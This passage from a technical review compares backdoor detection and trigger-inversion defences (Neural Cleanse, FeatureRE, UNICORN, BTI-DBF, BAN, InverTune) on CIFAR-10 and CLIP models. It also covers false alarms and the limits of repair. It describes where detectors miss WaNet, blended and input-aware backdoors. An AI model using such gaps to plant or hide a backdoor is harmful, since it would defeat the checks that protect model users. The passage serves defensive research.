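Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the figures don't measure false alarms. FeatureRE also did far worse here than in its own paper, where it flagged 19 of 20 input-aware models on the same dataset and type of network. Flagging a model is easier than naming the right label, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. FeatureRE appears to depend heavily on its settings.

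An ablation shows that BTI-DBF depends heavily on the division of features. Without it, the second step changes all features as much as the limit on the image allows. On CIFAR-10, this version identified the correct label in only 24% of trials on WaNet and 22% on the input-aware attack, compared with 10% for random guessing. Even for patches, the rate fell from 100% to 68%. A flexible trigger with a limit on image distance is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor on its own, as expected from the argument about adversarial changes.

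In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the first step. Nothing in the formula stops m from keeping every feature. The model then classifies clean images as well as usual from the kept features. The other features are all zero, so with ten classes the model's loss on them should be close to that of a random guess, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. In one of their examples, the mask kept 8,189 of 8,192 features and the loss was exactly this value. This solution satisfies both goals without revealing anything about a backdoor.

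To fix this, they added the norm of the feature mask as a penalty. The next table shows how many of 20 CIFAR-10 models BTI-DBF flagged before and after this change.

| Models | Original BTI-DBF | With a penalty on the feature mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 5 | 18 |
| Blended noise | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 |

A size penalty is therefore still useful when the search runs in feature space, where it counts features instead of pixels. The original method's misses also conflict with the results in the paper that introduced it, which were perfect for all four attacks on this dataset. The two teams used different criteria and trained their own models.

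### False alarms in an outside test

Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran the methods on 60 CIFAR-10 models of each kind, 20 for each of three network types. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing their own detector with competing ones, but they tested all the methods on the same models.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
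| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 |

The methods with freer triggers flagged between 15% and 33% of the clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. These figures reflect adjustments that Xu, Liu and colleagues made to UNICORN and FeatureRE. With its default settings, UNICORN found triggers that worked on any model, so it flagged every model, including clean ones. FeatureRE's default limits were too strict for it to find even patches. Some of the remaining false alarms may be natural trojans, which are real weaknesses that no attacker planted.

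Counting false alarms changes the comparison between methods most for WaNet. UNICORN flagged 55 of the 60 WaNet models and Neural Cleanse flagged 34, but the average of the share of WaNet models flagged and the share of clean models passed is 78% for Neural Cleanse and 79% to 83% for the other three methods. A defender who cares equally about both kinds of error would gain little from the freer methods. These results also weaken the claim that a mask search can't detect WaNet. Neural Cleanse flagged more than half of the infected models with no false alarms, so the backdoor must have caused most of those detections.

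On the input-aware attack, by contrast, the same average rises from 50% for Neural Cleanse, no better than chance, to between 70% and 88%. Letting the trigger vary between images therefore fixed a real failure. On patches, however, the average falls from 97% to between 74% and 87%. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves weaker traces in the features than WaNet or the input-aware attack, so methods that look for strong traces can miss it.

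Neural Cleanse also flagged 59 of the 60 models whose trigger was noise blended over the whole image at 20% opacity, again with its trigger form and size test unchanged.

FeatureRE and UNICORN may also raise more false alarms because they judge each label against a fixed success rate, which flags every easy label even if all the labels are equally easy to reach. If UNICORN's false alarms were independent across the ten labels, a rate of 33% per model would mean about 4% per label, and almost every clean model with 200 labels would raise at least one. The rate probably varies with the dataset, though, since FeatureRE flagged none of the five clean 200-class ImageNet models in the FeatureRE paper's own test.

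*BAN* proposes a detector that works without reconstructing a trigger. It disturbs the model's weights, keeps only the suspicious features and checks whether the errors concentrate on one label. In the paper's tests, it flagged 59 of 60 models for both WaNet and the input-aware attack, and no clean models. A defender may therefore be able to detect a backdoor without being able to describe its trigger.

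### Repair without an accurate trigger

*REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence without inversion, argues that poor inverted triggers limit the defences that depend on them. In its example, BTI-DBF, used to clean incoming images, recovered a patch trigger well and could remove it. For a blended trigger, the recovered pattern differed greatly from the real one, and the cleaning worked poorly. According to *REFINE*, training on such a pattern may damage an image's ordinary content while leaving the attacker's trigger largely intact.

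This objection applies more to cleaning images than to detecting backdoors, since only cleaning requires the trigger the attacker used. The blended trigger is also the same on every image, and a mask can express it exactly, so the failure has little to do with warps or sample-specific triggers.

*REFINE* calls the difficulty inherent, because the defender knows nothing about the trigger in advance. The other evidence on blended triggers is mixed. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that cleaning images with BTI-DBF cut the success rate of a blended-noise attack on CIFAR-10 from 97.3% to 1.0%, and that retraining the model with it cut the rate to 7.9%. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tried the retraining, the backdoor still worked on every image, but their noise had twice the opacity, which may have made the backdoor harder to remove. Adding a penalty on the feature mask raised detection of blended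 backdoors from none to all 20, so part of the difficulty seems to come from the method rather than the defender's ignorance.

A mask and pattern may also be enough to repair a model even when they can't express the trigger. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to the original mask and pattern to remove backdoors from the image-and-text model CLIP, but changes how the defender identifies the target label. The defender first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, applies it to clean images and chooses the label whose share of the predictions rises most. The defender then searches for a mask and pattern for that label only.

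Sun and colleagues still penalise the mask norm during the search, but they don't use it to decide which label is suspicious. Other terms in the objective move the triggered image towards the text of the target label while keeping it similar to the original in both appearance and the model's internal representation. They then find the neurons that respond to the inverted trigger and retrain those neurons to respond as they do to clean images.

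The method brought the success rate of most of the six tested attacks below 1%. For BadCLIP, a strong attack designed for this kind of model, the rate fell from 98.36% to 0.49%. These figures measure how well the whole procedure disables a backdoor, and do not show that the inverted trigger reproduces the attacker's. The retraining can succeed even if the two triggers activate only some of the same neurons. The argument that a mask and a pattern cannot express a warp holds for any model, and good repair results do not refute it.

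Sun and colleagues observe that adversarial images and triggered images lie far apart in the model's internal representation, even though both move towards the target label. They conclude that adversarial changes exploit a weakness left by the backdoor without imitating its trigger. If so, a mask and pattern could exploit the same weakness in a model whose trigger is a warp or a filter.

Some label's share always rises most, even in a clean model, so the rule for choosing the target label can't establish that there is a backdoor. A low success rate after repair doesn't prove that the model is clean either. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since other vulnerabilities may remain. To find out whether a mask and pattern can substitute for a warp in CLIP, researchers could measure how often the inverted trigger works on new images before any retraining, and compare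 that rate with the rate for the best mask of the same norm in a clean model.
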